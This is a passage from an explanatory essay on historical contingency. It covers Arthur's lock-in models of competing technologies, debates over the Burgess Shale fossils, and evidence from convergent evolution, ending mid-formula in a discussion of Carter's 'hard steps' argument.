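Arthur calls the accidents that fix the order of arrival "historical small events", and he defines them as events outside the observer's knowledge. He doesn't need the world to be random, only to contain more detail than the observer's model of it. His rerun is therefore a replay from starts that the observer can't distinguish. The market is decided by the accumulation of a hundred or so arrivals, most of which nobody would think to record, rather than by any single one. Changing the first arrival from an S-type to an R-type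 raises A's chance only from 45% to 55%.

How evenly tastes are split also matters a great deal. If 55% of arrivals are R-types, the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives A an 88% chance of winning, and if 60% are, it gives A 98%. The distance to the barriers matters too. With a 51 to 49 split, A wins only 60% of the time if the barriers are 10 adopters away, but 98% of the time if they are 100 away, because a slight majority has more time to take effect. The barriers are far apart when people care much more about their own tastes than about what others have adopted. Luck therefore has most influence when tastes are nearly balanced and people are easily swayed by what others have adopted.

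### Constant, diminishing and increasing returns

Arthur runs the same model with other kinds of returns and compares the results. He calls an outcome predictable if the observer can forecast market shares more and more accurately as the market grows. It is flexible if a small subsidy or tax, introduced at any stage, can still change a later adopter's choice. It is efficient if adopters never pass over options that would have given them higher returns than the ones they took.

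| Returns to adoption | Predictable | Flexible | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diminishing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | No | No | Not guaranteed |

With constant returns, every adopter always chooses the technology they prefer, and there are no absorbing barriers. Adoptions then behave like tosses of a fair coin, so the shares approach an even split although the gap in the number of adopters tends to widen. A tiny subsidy changes nobody's choice, since each type of adopter prefers its own technology by a fixed margin.

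Under diminishing returns, a technology gets worse as more people adopt it. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. If A gets too far ahead, even R-types choose B, so the barriers push the lead back towards zero instead of trapping it. The market splits evenly in every run, and small subsidies keep having some effect because the lead keeps returning to the points where people switch.

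The order of arrival decides market shares only under increasing returns. Even then, an observer can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one. The monopoly is as certain as the even split under diminishing returns. Whether the outcome is robust or fragile therefore depends on whether it is described as "a monopoly" or as "A wins".

### When the worse technology wins

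Lock-in interests economists partly because the better technology does not always win. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, an introduction to Arthur's 1989 article, Page says Arthur showed that the prevailing view that markets choose the best technology holds only under certain conditions.

The worse technology can win by luck. Suppose that both types value an extra adopter equally, but the S-types' taste for B is three times as strong as the R-types' taste for A, so that A needs a lead of 15 adopters to win over an S-type, while B needs a lead of only 5 to win over an R-type. People would then be better off on average if everyone used B. Yet when neither technology has any adopters at the start, A still wins in 5 runs out of 20. Each technology's chance of winning here is proportional to how strongly its supporters prefer it, so the better one is more likely to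 win but not certain to.

The other way involves no luck. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, and A yields $10 + n_A$ while B yields $4 + 3n_B$. The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The second compares 11 with 4 and also chooses A, as does everyone after. Yet if everyone had chosen B, the fourth adopter would have done equally well, the group's total payoff would have been equal by the seventh, and the hundredth adopter would have received 301 instead of 109. Arthur gives this case in general form and observes that the outcome is trivially predictable.

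People often confuse these two cases. The dominance of an inferior technology is not evidence that the market's history was fragile, because in the second case every replay produces the same bad result. A fragile outcome also need not be bad, since nobody on Arthur's island is worse off for driving on the left.

The second case also shows why timing matters for policy. A government that wanted B would have to offer the first adopter a little over 6, but after a hundred people had chosen A, it would have to offer the next one more than 106. Arthur advises governments with a clear favourite to steer adoption towards it at the outset, though he concedes that it can be hard to know early which technology will prove worthwhile.

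### What the models leave out

In Arthur's model, adopters can't wait, don't look ahead and never change their minds, and nobody owns either technology or sets its price. Arthur states most of these assumptions himself and defends them as simplifications. Relaxing them often makes the outcome predictable again, though less reliably than one might expect.

Adding foresight would make no difference in the example just given. Each adopter gets the version available on the day, so the first person to choose B would lose 6 and only later adopters would benefit from the improvements. Expectations do matter where people benefit from future users as well as past ones, as with a technical standard. If everyone can see that B will be better once it is common, and knows that the others can see it too, they may all choose B at once, and the order of arrival becomes irrelevant. But Arthur warned in 1983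 that expectations "founded on very little" can also become self-fulfilling, and he found in his 1989 article that rational expectations can make lock-in worse. Foresight makes the result predictable only if people have a common reason to expect the same winner.

An owner of B could solve the problem by subsidizing early adopters. It would pay the first just over 6 and the second just over 3, after which B matches A without help. If A had no owner to compete, B's owner could charge the fourth adopter almost 3 and the fifth almost 6, and it would be in profit by the sixth. The better technology would then win every time, because its owner has the most to gain from subsidizing early users. But rivals can interfere. Pérez and Ponce (2013), in *Disruption costs, learning by doing, and the choice of technology*, model a firm that starts at a disadvantage when it adopts a new technology and needs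 customers to learn how to use it. A competitor that expects to profit later may capture those customers first. In their model, firms can fail to adopt technologies that would make everyone better off, although greater exposure to competition leads to more adoption. These failures result from the firms' calculations, so they would recur in every replay.

Converters between standards work by moving the barriers. Suppose that an adapter gives the users of each technology a fraction $c$ of the benefit of the other's network. An R-type's advantage from choosing A is then

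$$(a_R - b_R) + r(1-c)(n_A - n_B),$$

so the lead needed to change anyone's mind grows by a factor of $1/(1-c)$. An adapter that passes on 90% of the benefit moves the barriers from 10 to 100, which is the difference between a 60% and a 98% chance for the favourite when tastes split 51 to 49. A perfect adapter removes the barriers altogether, and the market behaves as it does under constant returns.

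Differences in quality can remove one of the possible outcomes. In the urn where 80% of customers copy and 20% choose for themselves, a 60 to 40 preference for red among the independent customers improves red's odds, but black can still end up with nearly four fifths of the market if early choices happen to favor it. If the preference is 70 to 30, the stable point at which black dominates no longer exists, and red finishes with about 93% in every run, regardless of the early choices.

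Real users also replace their equipment, and a few always go against the crowd. Here Page points to a standard theorem about processes with a finite number of states. If the rules don't change over time, and the process can get from any state to any other, however improbable the route, then it has a unique long-run distribution that doesn't depend on the starting point. Permanent lock-in therefore requires that some states be impossible to leave, or that the rules change. However, the theorem doesn't limit how long an escape takes, and an improbable one may take longer than the technology lasts.

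Arthur ended his 1983 paper by saying that it "remains to be empirically proven" whether any part of the actual economy has these properties. His mathematics shows that small events can lock in a market of sensible people, but not how often they do. To tell whether this happened in a particular market, such as typewriter keyboards or video recorders, which historians still argue about, someone would have to find out how evenly tastes were divided, how big a lead it took to change people's minds, and whether anyone had a reason to pay the early adopters.

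## The Burgess Shale fossils and what they show

In Arthur's models, luck can decide the outcome in a market. Gould claimed that luck really had decided which animals of the Cambrian seas survived. His argument rests on two claims about the fossils: that the Cambrian had more basic body plans than the world has now, and that the plans that survived had no visible advantage over the many that died out.

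### Gould's argument

The claim about body plans concerns disparity, the range of anatomical designs, rather than diversity, the number of species. Gould points out that three species of mouse are as diverse as an elephant, a tree and an ant, but far less disparate. He saw modern animal life as having many species but few anatomical designs. Nearly 80% of described animal species are arthropods, jointed-legged animals such as insects, spiders and crabs.

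The Burgess animals seemed to vary widely in their basic designs. In his review *Wonderful Crucible*, Berry (1998) counts nine previously unknown phyla among the 28 restudied animals in Gould's table. A phylum is one of the main divisions of the animal kingdom, and only about 35 exist today. Among the arthropods alone, the Cambridge palaeontologist Harry Whittington and his colleagues reconstructed about 25 basic designs, four of which led to major later groups.

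To explain why new designs didn't replace the lost ones, Gould considered several ideas, including a model by the theorist Stuart Kauffman. In the model, body plans sit on a landscape of peaks, where a higher peak means a more successful animal. A new body plan is a long jump to a random peak, and it survives only if that peak is higher than the old one. The first jump has about an even chance of succeeding. After each success, fewer peaks are higher than the current one and the expected wait for the next success doubles, so the tenth takes more than a thousand tries. On this model, a burst of new body plans followed by a freeze would happen in nearly every replay, whichever plans survived.

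The claim that survivors had no advantage began as a warning against circular reasoning. *Anomalocaris*, the largest Cambrian predator, had a ring-shaped jaw that could not close completely. People can blame the jaw for its extinction, but they would have credited the same jaw if *Anomalocaris* had flourished. Gould therefore insisted that a claim of superiority should rest on anatomy that someone could have judged before the outcome was known. The specialists could find no such evidence that the survivors were superior. Whittington thought that *Aysheaia*, a slow animal that lived around sponges, might be related to the ancestors of insects, but he admitted that nobody looking at it in the Cambrian would have guessed this.

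The survivors may have had advantages that the fossils don't show, because a flattened fossil preserves little of an animal's physiology, its larvae or its resistance to disease. Gould conceded that nobody knew that the die-off had been a lottery. His argument does not show that the survivors were no better than the animals that died out, though it is a good reply to people who assume they were better.

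### Random branching on a computer

Gould had worked with lotteries of this kind long before he wrote about the Burgess Shale. The historian David Sepkoski (2016), in an article also called *Replaying Life's Tape*, traces the metaphor to computer simulations that Gould and other palaeontologists began in the early 1970s. In the best known of these, every lineage had the same fixed chances of splitting, dying out or carrying on at each step. The program then grouped the lineages into clades, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. Some clades grew and died out much as real fossil groups had, even though no lineage had an advantage over another.

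A simplified version has an exact solution. Start with 100 lineages, and let each one split at an average rate of 0.1 per unit of time and die out at the same rate. The chance that a founder still has living descendants after time $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+0.1t},$$

which is 10% at $t = 90$. About ten of the 100 founders then have descendants, with about ten species each, so the total number of species has hardly changed. These are the proportions in Gould's own example, and they require neither a catastrophe nor superior design.

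Chance is much less likely to eliminate a large group. Over the same period, a group that starts with $n$ species loses all of them with probability $0.9^n$, which is 90% for a single species but only about 0.5% for 50. Chance could therefore plausibly decide which body plans survive only while each plan belongs to a handful of species. Gould reported that, trilobites aside, each surviving arthropod group had one or two representatives in the Burgess Shale. His report is consistent with this condition, although more species must have been alive worldwide than are found at one fossil site.

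### Turning *Hallucigenia* over

In 1977 Conway Morris reconstructed *Hallucigenia* as an animal that walked on stiff spines and had a row of tentacles along its back. In 1991 Lars Ramsköld and Hou Xianguang used older Cambrian fossils from Chengjiang in China to show that this reconstruction was upside down. The spines were armour on the animal's back, and the tentacles were legs. Ramsköld reported a second row of legs a year later. The new reconstruction showed that *Hallucigenia*, one of Gould's strangest animals, was related to the velvet worms, soft-bodied creatures that still live in damp forests.

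Palaeontologists identified relatives of other odd fossils once they separated crown groups from stem groups. A crown group is the last common ancestor of a group's living members and all of that ancestor's descendants. Its stem group is made up of extinct animals that branched off earlier but are more closely related to that crown group than to any other living group. *Tyrannosaurus*, for example, belongs to the stem group of birds because it is more closely related to them than to crocodiles, the birds' closest living relatives. Stem animals usually have some of the crown group's features, lack others, and have some of their own, so they don't fit into any modern group if membership requires the full list of its features.

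*Anomalocaris* had jointed limbs like an arthropod's, but only a single pair, on its head, which it used for grasping. *3D morphology of the Cambrian bivalved arthropod Sunella informs about head segmentation* (2026) treats its group, the radiodonts, as confidently placed on the earliest branch of the arthropod line. A 1996 study by Graham Budd also placed *Opabinia*, which had five eyes and a flexible trunk ending in a claw, on the arthropod stem. By 2005, when Briggs and Fortey published *Wonderful strife*, researchers had found similar positions on the evolutionary tree for most of the problematic Cambrian animals.

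This undermines Gould's count of phyla but doesn't change the animals' anatomy, such as *Opabinia*'s five eyes. Gould argued in 1991 that a family tree shows the order in which lineages branched, not how different they became, and that palaeontologists should measure anatomy directly. Counting phyla was a poor way to measure those differences anyway, because biologists drew the boundaries around groups that happened to survive. If *Opabinia*'s descendants filled the oceans today, biologists might well give them their own phylum.

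New finds often combine recognizable ancestry with a strange body. Radiodonts had seemed fairly uniform in how their bodies were divided into segments. *Early evolvability in arthropod tagmosis exemplified by a new radiodont* (Moysiuk and Caron, 2025) describes *Mosura*, a small Burgess animal with up to 26 trunk segments, more than any other known radiodont. *Exotic cuticular specializations in a Cambrian scalidophoran* (Mussini and Butterfield, 2025) describes a Canadian animal whose teeth and hooks closely match those of known scalidophorans, a group of mostly burrowing worms. It also had branching projections unlike anything in its known relatives, living or fossil.

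### Measuring disparity

To measure disparity, researchers score each animal on many anatomical features. If two animals differ in 30 features out of 100, the distance between them is 0.3, and the average distance over all pairs is one simple measure of disparity. Researchers can also use the scores to place each animal at a point in an abstract "morphospace" and measure how much of that space a group covers.

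Briggs, Fortey and Wills (1992) compared Cambrian arthropods with living ones in *Morphological disparity in the Cambrian* and found a similar range of forms in both. They concluded that people had overestimated Cambrian disparity by setting aside as "problematic" any animal that did not fit a classification based on living ones. They have used four measures based on overall anatomy and two based on family trees, and none showed the Cambrian animals to be markedly more disparate than living ones.

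The palaeontologist Mike Foote and Gould replied in *Science* later that year. Equal disparity means that arthropods had already reached something like their modern range of forms by about 30 million years into the Cambrian, with far fewer species. This contradicts Gould's claim that the range later collapsed, but it still looks like an exceptional burst. Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran*, also find that rates of anatomical and molecular change peaked in the Ediacaran (the period before the Cambrian) and the earliest Cambrian, then declined.

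The range of forms changed differently over time in different groups. The head shapes of agnostids, small trilobite-like arthropods, were most varied fairly early in the Cambrian and became less varied afterwards, according to *Morphological Evolution and Extinction of Eodiscids and Agnostoid Arthropods* (2024). Among priapulids, a group of marine worms, Wills (1998), in *Cambrian and Recent disparity*, found no support for a collapse in the range of forms after the Cambrian. He also found that Cambrian and living priapulids overlap little in morphospace. Particular designs can therefore disappear without the overall range shrinking. If that is typical, the range of body plans may be fairly robust even though individual plans are easily lost.

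Fossils older than the Burgess Shale complicate the choice of starting point. The Jiangchuan fossils, from 554 to 539 million years ago, include early comb jellies and relatives of starfish (Live Science, *Fossil site in China reveals bevy of complex creatures*, 2026). *Dawn of segmented bilaterians unveiled by soft-bodied fossils in microbial pseudomorphs* (Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a variety of segmented animals from the very base of the Cambrian. At Chengjiang, stem arthropods already lived alongside recognizable members of crown groups (Strausfeld, Andrew and colleagues, *Brain anatomy of the Cambrian fossil Jianfengia multisegmentalis informs euarthropod phylogeny*, 2025). A replay from the Burgess Shale, about 508 million years ago, would thus start well into the diversification, when some of the lineages that eventually succeeded were already separate.

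Conway Morris and Gould debated the matter in "Showdown on the Burgess Shale", published in *Natural History* in 1998. By then Conway Morris was finding relatives for animals he had once thought unclassifiable, and he thought that ordinary competition, rather than chance as Gould believed, decided which lineages survived. In his book that year, he attributed some of Gould's emphasis on chance to ideology, and Gould replied that Conway Morris had strong personal preferences of his own. Berry thinks this part of the quarrel distracts from a much older disagreement among biologists about the relative importance of chance and selection. He sides with Conway Morris on competition but still thinks the Burgess fauna had an extraordinary range of forms, even if half of its odd animals do not belong in phyla of their own.

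### Was survival a lottery?

Reclassifying the Burgess Shale animals doesn't settle whether survival was a lottery, because an animal on the arthropod stem can die out by bad luck as easily as one in a phylum of its own. Turner wrote in 2011 that the idea of random sorting among species was still largely untested.

Berry's evidence against a lottery is that hardly any recognized phylum seems to have died out since. Even the priapulids, which lost the best habitats to other animals, survived all five of the largest mass extinctions. But a lottery among species would rarely destroy a phylum. According to Gould, the worst extinction, at the end of the Permian, killed up to 96% of marine species. If each species had independently had a 96% chance of dying out, a phylum with 100 species would have had only a 1.7% chance of vanishing ($0.96^{100}$). One with 20 species would have had a 44% chance,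 so the priapulids may simply have been lucky.

One way to look for selection is to track a group's position in morphospace over time. *Distinct causes underlie double-peaked trilobite morphological disparity in cephalic shape* (2024) explains that non-selective extinction can shrink the space a group occupies, while a shift in the group's centre means its average shape has changed. The centre should shift if losses fall mainly on one side of the space. This test can miss selection on anything that shape does not reflect, such as where an animal lived.

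Habitat seems to have affected survival in the Sinsk extinction, about 513.5 million years ago. The extinction wiped out an estimated 41 to 49% of marine species, according to NDTV's *Ancient Fossils In China Reveal Secrets Of Earth's First Mass Extinction* (2026). Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) reports that researchers had relied largely on shelly animals from shallow water and had inferred that sea life became scarce afterwards. Then a team led by Zhu Maoyan excavated the Huayuan fossils, a deep-water community from about 1.5 million years after the extinction. The team examined 8,681 specimens and identified 153 species from 16 major groups, according to The Japan News' *Chinese Fossils Show Marine Animals Thriving More Than 500 Million Years Ago* (2026). Some of the animals also occur in the Burgess Shale.

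Zhu concludes that the extinction hit deep water less hard and that some lineages survived there. The community's richness so long after the extinction could also be partly due to recovery, and NDTV mentions that deep water may have been a centre of new evolution as well as a refuge. If Zhu is right, lineages did not have equal odds of surviving, but the difference came from depth rather than better anatomy.

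Gould had allowed for this. He thought that during a catastrophe, animals might survive because of features that had evolved for other reasons. In his example, a pond dries up and the best-adapted fish all die, but a clumsy lungfish lives because it can breathe air.

The end-Cretaceous extinction, when an asteroid struck about 66 million years ago, provides better evidence that mass extinctions change which traits help lineages survive. In 1986 the palaeontologist David Jablonski compared the survival of marine snails and bivalves in ordinary times and across the extinction. In ordinary times, lineages lasted longer if they had many species, if those species were widespread, or if their larvae fed while drifting in the sea. None of these traits helped in the mass extinction, but a wide geographical range for the lineage as a whole did, even if each of its species had a small range. Foote's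 *Contingency and Convergence* (1998) cites this work as part of the background to Gould's emphasis on contingency.

Jablonski's result is evidence against survival being a pure lottery, but it supports Gould's broader claim that success in normal times doesn't guarantee survival. In a strict replay that begins shortly before the impact, the asteroid strikes again and widespread lineages again do better. In an altered replay where it misses, the ordinary rules continue and other lineages may do better, so survival can differ greatly between replays even if it follows definite rules in each.

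Palaeontologists don't know exactly when most of the odd Burgess lineages ended. Few fossils come from the last part of the Cambrian, and some researchers have suspected an environmental crisis. Russell Bicknell, who helped describe a new arthropod from that time, suggests in The Brighter Side of News' *500-million-year-old fossil rewrites a missing chapter of Earth's history* (2026) that people may have been searching the wrong rocks. If so, some lineages that seem to have died out may have survived long after their last known fossils, and researchers would need to know which were still alive when an extinction began to test whether it was selective.

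### Waiting times

Foote proposes measuring contingency by comparing how long conditions have suited a feature of life with how long the feature has existed. This method does not require explaining why particular animals died. A long delay between opportunity and appearance suggests contingency, and a short one suggests near inevitability. Reefs are intermediate, because they have existed for much of the time since the Cambrian but can take millions of years to return after an extinction. Consciousness appears highly contingent by this test, since on Foote's reading it has not existed for long.

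He applies the same test to Conway Morris's claim that a large, fast filter-feeder was almost bound to evolve, asking why, if so, whales or anything like them took so long to appear. One suggestion is that changes connected with suckling first allowed mammals to close off the passage from mouth to lungs. Whales could then swim fast with their mouths open, which would have drowned a reptile. The delay would make sense if only an animal that had already evolved the right throat for another purpose could fill the niche. However, Foote's measure relies on someone deciding when conditions became favourable, and Conway Morris could reply that they weren't favourable until that throat existed.

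## Convergent evolution in nature

Foote asked why whales took so long to appear, whereas Conway Morris's own evidence is how often separate lineages have evolved the same features. He set it out at length in *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003). He thinks life may begin very rarely, but that once it has begun on a planet like ours, something much like a human mind is almost bound to follow.

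### The case for near-inevitable minds

One of his main examples is the camera eye, in which a lens focuses an image onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells, the retina. Humans and octopuses both have camera eyes, but their last common ancestor lived more than half a billion years ago and had at most simple light-sensing organs. The wiring also suggests that the two eyes evolved separately. In vertebrates the nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes a blind spot, whereas in octopuses they run behind the retina and there is no blind spot. Box jellyfish and some marine worms have camera eyes too. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of perhaps 40 independent origins for image-forming eyes of all kinds.

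Other complex features have also evolved more than once. Blount, Lenski and Losos report in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) that sabre teeth evolved at least three times in the Carnivora (the order that includes cats and dogs), once in the creodonts (an extinct group of flesh-eating mammals), and once in South American marsupials. Scossa, Bulut and colleagues report in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (2026) that plants have evolved two water-saving forms of photosynthesis, C4 at least 61 times and CAM at least 66 times.

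As examples of convergence in intelligence, Conway Morris cites apes, dolphins and crows, which have large brains for their size and complicated social lives, though their last common ancestor had neither. Octopuses also use tools, and they are more distantly related, since the ancestor they share with mammals was presumably a tiny worm. If intelligence has evolved this often, the loss of our own lineage would only have delayed the evolution of something like us.

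Blount and his co-authors identify three assumptions in this reasoning: that the same conditions keep recurring, that few designs work well in them, and that populations reliably find those designs. The best places to check all three are similar habitats that different ancestors colonized separately.

### Lizards on four islands

About 140 species of *Anolis* lizards live in the Caribbean, more than three quarters of them on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. Species that live side by side divide up the vegetation. One kind sits head-down near the base of a tree and uses its long legs to jump to the ground and chase insects. Another is slender and short-legged and creeps along twigs. Others live in the canopy, in the grass or on the trunk. Biologists call these specialists ecomorphs. *Historical contingency and determinism in replicated adaptive radiations of island lizards* (Losos,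 Jackman and colleagues, 1998) compared the lizards' measurements and found the same set of ecomorphs on all four islands, with a few gaps, such as the lack of a grass specialist on Jamaica.

The team tested whether the ecomorphs match across islands because each evolved once and then spread, which would make a twig lizard from Cuba a close relative of a twig lizard from Puerto Rico. They sequenced more than 1,400 letters of mitochondrial DNA and built a family tree. With two possible exceptions, members of the same ecomorph on different islands were not close relatives. The best tree required at least 17 changes from one ecomorph to another, and the data were also compatible with 15 or 16 changes but no fewer. If each of the half-dozen ecomorphs had evolved only once, about six changes would have been enough.

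Losos and his colleagues describe the islands as four replays of the tape, though the replays were altered because each island had its own founding lizards and geography. The result therefore counts most directly against contingency in Beatty's causal-dependence sense, because different starts led to the same set of specialists, as in his marble example. It also counts against the unpredictability sense. Mutations must have arisen in a different order on each island, and if that alone could have led the lizards to evolve differently, the four islands would be unlikely to have the same specialists.

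The islands do differ in detail. The same ecomorph has rarely evolved twice on one island, probably because a lineage already living on the twigs, for example, keeps others out. Which lineage evolves into an island's twig lizard may therefore depend on which reached the twigs first, as in Arthur's market, where a monopoly was certain but it was uncertain who would win it. Only repeated runs from the same starting point, as in a laboratory experiment, could show which of Beatty's senses of contingency applies to these details.

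Anoles are also an unusually favourable case. Losos wrote in 2010 that repeated radiations like theirs are rare and usually involve closely related animals that disperse poorly and live on islands or in lakes in the same region.

### One niche, different tools

Woodpeckers hammer into dead wood with their beaks and pull out grubs with a long, bristly tongue. Madagascar has no woodpeckers, but it has the aye-aye, a lemur that gnaws into the wood with chisel-like teeth and hooks the grubs out with a long, flexible finger. Blount and his colleagues argue that calling these animals convergent overlooks how differently they get the same food. Birds have no teeth or hands and primates have no beaks, so each lineage adapted the body parts it had inherited.

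Conway Morris can reply that the niche existed and something filled it, and he is right at that level of description. But the anatomy of the animal that fills a niche depends on its ancestor. This matters for his claim about minds, because "humanlike" could describe either the niche or the way an animal fills it. An octopus lineage that developed technology might have as little else in common with us as the aye-aye has with a woodpecker.

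New Zealand raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. It has no native land mammals except bats, so it resembles a replay of evolution with most of the mammals removed. It has kiwis, flightless parrots and giant snails, and it had moas and giant eagles until people arrived. Blount and his co-authors use it to argue against the idea that life on other Earth-like planets would look much like ours. But they also mention a New Zealand bat that spends much of its time on the ground, and quote a description of it as the bat family's attempt to make a mouse, which sounds like a rough convergence.

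### Counting the failures

A list of convergences doesn't show how often the same conditions failed to produce the same trait. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times, but nobody knows how many other predators faced the same conditions without evolving them. Sabre teeth would be close to inevitable if they evolved in five out of six cases, but rare if they evolved in five out of 500. A sceptic can also list organisms that evolved only once, such as elephants, chameleons, the platypus and *Welwitschia*, a desert plant with just two leaves. Blount and his colleagues concede that the evidence amounts to competing lists of examples.

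One remedy is to choose the places first and then see what evolved in them. The lizard study did this with islands, which is why Jamaica's missing grass specialist counts as a failure. Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026), in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, did something similar with springs full of hydrogen sulfide, which kills most animals at very low concentrations. Ten lineages of livebearing fish, spanning about 40 million years of divergence, have independently colonized such springs in Mexico, Florida and the Dominican Republic. The researchers took gill samples from 118 fish from these lineages and ten relatives in ordinary water, and measured the activity of 11,390 genes. For each of the 45 possible pairs of spring lineages, they then counted the genes whose activity had shifted in the same way.

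The number of shared shifts per pair ranged from 0 to 412. Some genes, including several that help to break down the poison, had shifted in as many as 38 of the 45 pairs. Tobler and his colleagues tested whether differences between the springs or evolutionary distance between the fish could explain the range. Pairs from less similar springs shared fewer shifts (a coefficient of −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.51 to −0.17), while evolutionary distance had no clear effect (0.13, from −0.22 to 0.44). The springs are all toxic, but they differ in temperature, acidity and climate, and the fish seem to have responded to those differences too. Two lineages that fail to converge may therefore have faced different problems, in which case the failure is not evidence of contingency. This possibility also weakens the sceptic's list of one-offs as evidence of contingency.

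Ten lineages are not many, though, and the interval for the effect of evolutionary distance includes a moderate effect. Part of the ecological pattern may also come from the Dominican spring, whose environment was an outlier and whose fish shared no shifts with several of the other lineages. Fish that entered a spring and died out left nothing to sample, so the study measures only how similarly the successful colonists adapted.

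### Shared genes

Blount and his colleagues think the clearest trend in the literature is that close relatives evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (2015) cites work by Conte and colleagues in which lineages reused the same genes less often the longer ago they had diverged. Adaptation to hydrogen sulfide may be an exception because the compound attacks cell machinery that nearly all animals share.

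If inherited genes help to produce the repeats, the repeats are not fully independent, and 40 origins of eyes might count as far fewer than 40 independent ones. The standard example is *Pax6*, a gene that animals as different as mice and flies inherited from a common ancestor and that helps to switch on their eye development. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory activated the mouse version in parts of a fly where eyes don't normally grow, and extra eyes grew there. They were compound fly eyes, so the mouse gene triggered eye development without specifying a mouse's eye.

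In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell distinguishes convergence within a body plan from convergence across body plans. Convergence within a body plan, which would include the anoles, is compatible with Gould's view because the lineages share developmental machinery, as McConwell and Currie argued about colour vision in mammals. Convergence between animals as differently built as octopuses and vertebrates is much better evidence for Conway Morris's view, because their different histories should have led them to evolve differently. Powell thinks minds of some kind meet this stricter standard because they evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, but he doesn't extend the conclusion to humanlike technological intelligence.

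According to Scossa and colleagues, Gould eventually made a similar distinction, using "convergence" only for similar traits built by unrelated developmental mechanisms and "parallelism" for the rest. They object that he never specified whether "the same mechanism" meant the same mutation, the same gene or the same pathway. The distinction also doesn't neatly match how closely species are related, since the same change in a protein affects coat colour in both beach mice and mammoths.

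Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026) suggest in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* that shared genes can themselves be a product of convergence. In their model, how a body part develops depends on the activity of each of a set of regulatory genes. Suppose there are two such genes, with activities $x_1$ and $x_2$, and selection favours one trait that requires $x_1 + x_2 = 10$. One lineage can evolve it with activities of 10 and 0, and another with 5 and 5. If selection also favours a second trait that requires $x_1 - x_2 = 4$, only 7 and 3 meet both requirements, so every lineage that evolves both traits must end up with the same gene activity.

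The simulations used 50 regulatory genes and 20 lineages. In one set, the lineages first drifted apart and then came under selection for the same target. When the target involved few traits, each lineage evolved a solution close to its starting point, so the lineages stayed different. The more traits the target involved, the more similar their gene activity became. So even if the common ancestor of flies and mice had no eye, both might use *Pax6* because few combinations of genes can build anything as complicated as an eye.

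This answers only part of the objection, because all 20 lineages had the same 50 genes. The model doesn't need an ancestral eye, but it does assume an ancestral toolkit, which makes convergence within a body plan ambiguous. The effect also weakened when the researchers let the genes' effects on the body evolve. Complicated targets were harder to reach, and lineages under selection on more than about 20 traits ended up noticeably less well adapted. Complexity may thus make convergence rarer while making lineages that do converge more alike in their genes. Plant chemistry fits the idea that complexity makes convergence rarer. Scossa and colleagues note that caffeine, a fairly simple molecule, occurs in scattered plant groups, whereas elaborate molecules such as the cancer drug paclitaxel occur in very few.

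### Traits that seem to have evolved once

Vermeij (2006), in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, tested whether apparently unique traits really are unique by comparing 23 innovations thought to be unique with 55 known to have evolved repeatedly. The first group included the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, according to UC Davis' summary, *Life, the Remake*. The supposedly unique innovations were significantly older than the repeated ones. Vermeij inferred that many of them had evolved more than once, but that evidence of the other cases had been lost over time.

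Extinction could easily make a repeated innovation look unique. Vermeij looked at groups that had independently evolved the same innovations fairly recently, and found that 50 to 75% of those with a fossil record contained five species or fewer. Mills and colleagues illustrate the point with photosynthesis in complex cells. The ancestors of plants and many algae acquired it more than a billion years ago by taking in a bacterium, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthesis in much the same way, from a different bacterium, about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would have recognized it as a second case.

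Vermeij's result shows that repeats could have vanished, but old innovations might also look unique because early evolution really was more open. Vermeij and Tracy Thomson have since catalogued 96 traits that were new to molluscs, and UC Davis reports that 46 of them arose in the first 96 million years and 50 in the next 444 million. The rate fell from about one every 2 million years to one every 9 million. This fits the view, for which Wong cites Vermeij, that contingency was a feature of the early periods, and it is closer to Gould's position than Vermeij's 2006 paper was.

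The first lineage to evolve a trait may prevent others from evolving it. Bacteria have evolved ways of living on light twice, using two unrelated kinds of pigment that suit different conditions. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (2026) argues that these two systems filled the available niches so thoroughly that no third could compete, even if one might have evolved readily in their absence. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the anoles' twigs. If this is common, the number of times a trait has evolved is a poor guide to how probable it was, because even a trait that was bound to evolve would appear only once if the first lineage to evolve it shut out the others.

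None of this helps Conway Morris much with human language and technology. They are recent, so a billion years of lost fossils can't explain why we see only one case. Mills and colleagues suggest that humanlike intelligence may have evolved several times among our extinct relatives and that our own species then took over the niche. That is possible, but Neanderthals shared nearly all of our ancestry, so by Powell's standard they would barely count as a second run. The better argument is that the ingredients of human intelligence, including tool use and learning from others, are scattered across distantly related animals. But as far as anyone can tell, they have combined in only one lineage.

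### Were there hard steps?

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter approached the question by considering when humans appeared, which was roughly halfway through the Sun's stable life of 10 billion years. Carter saw no reason for the pace of evolution to be related to the life of a star. If intelligence typically took far less time to evolve than the Sun allows, we should have appeared much earlier. He concluded that it typically takes far longer, and that we are on one of the rare planets where it happened in time, because observers can only find themselves on such planets.

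He attributed the delay to "hard steps", events that evolution needs on the way to observers but that are unlikely to happen even once in the time available. The chance of completing one such step grows in proportion to the time $t$, and the chance of completing $n$ of them in order grows roughly as $t^n$. Take only the lucky planets that finish all $n$ before life becomes impossible at time $T$. The chance that such a planet has finished by time $t$ is

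$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n,$$

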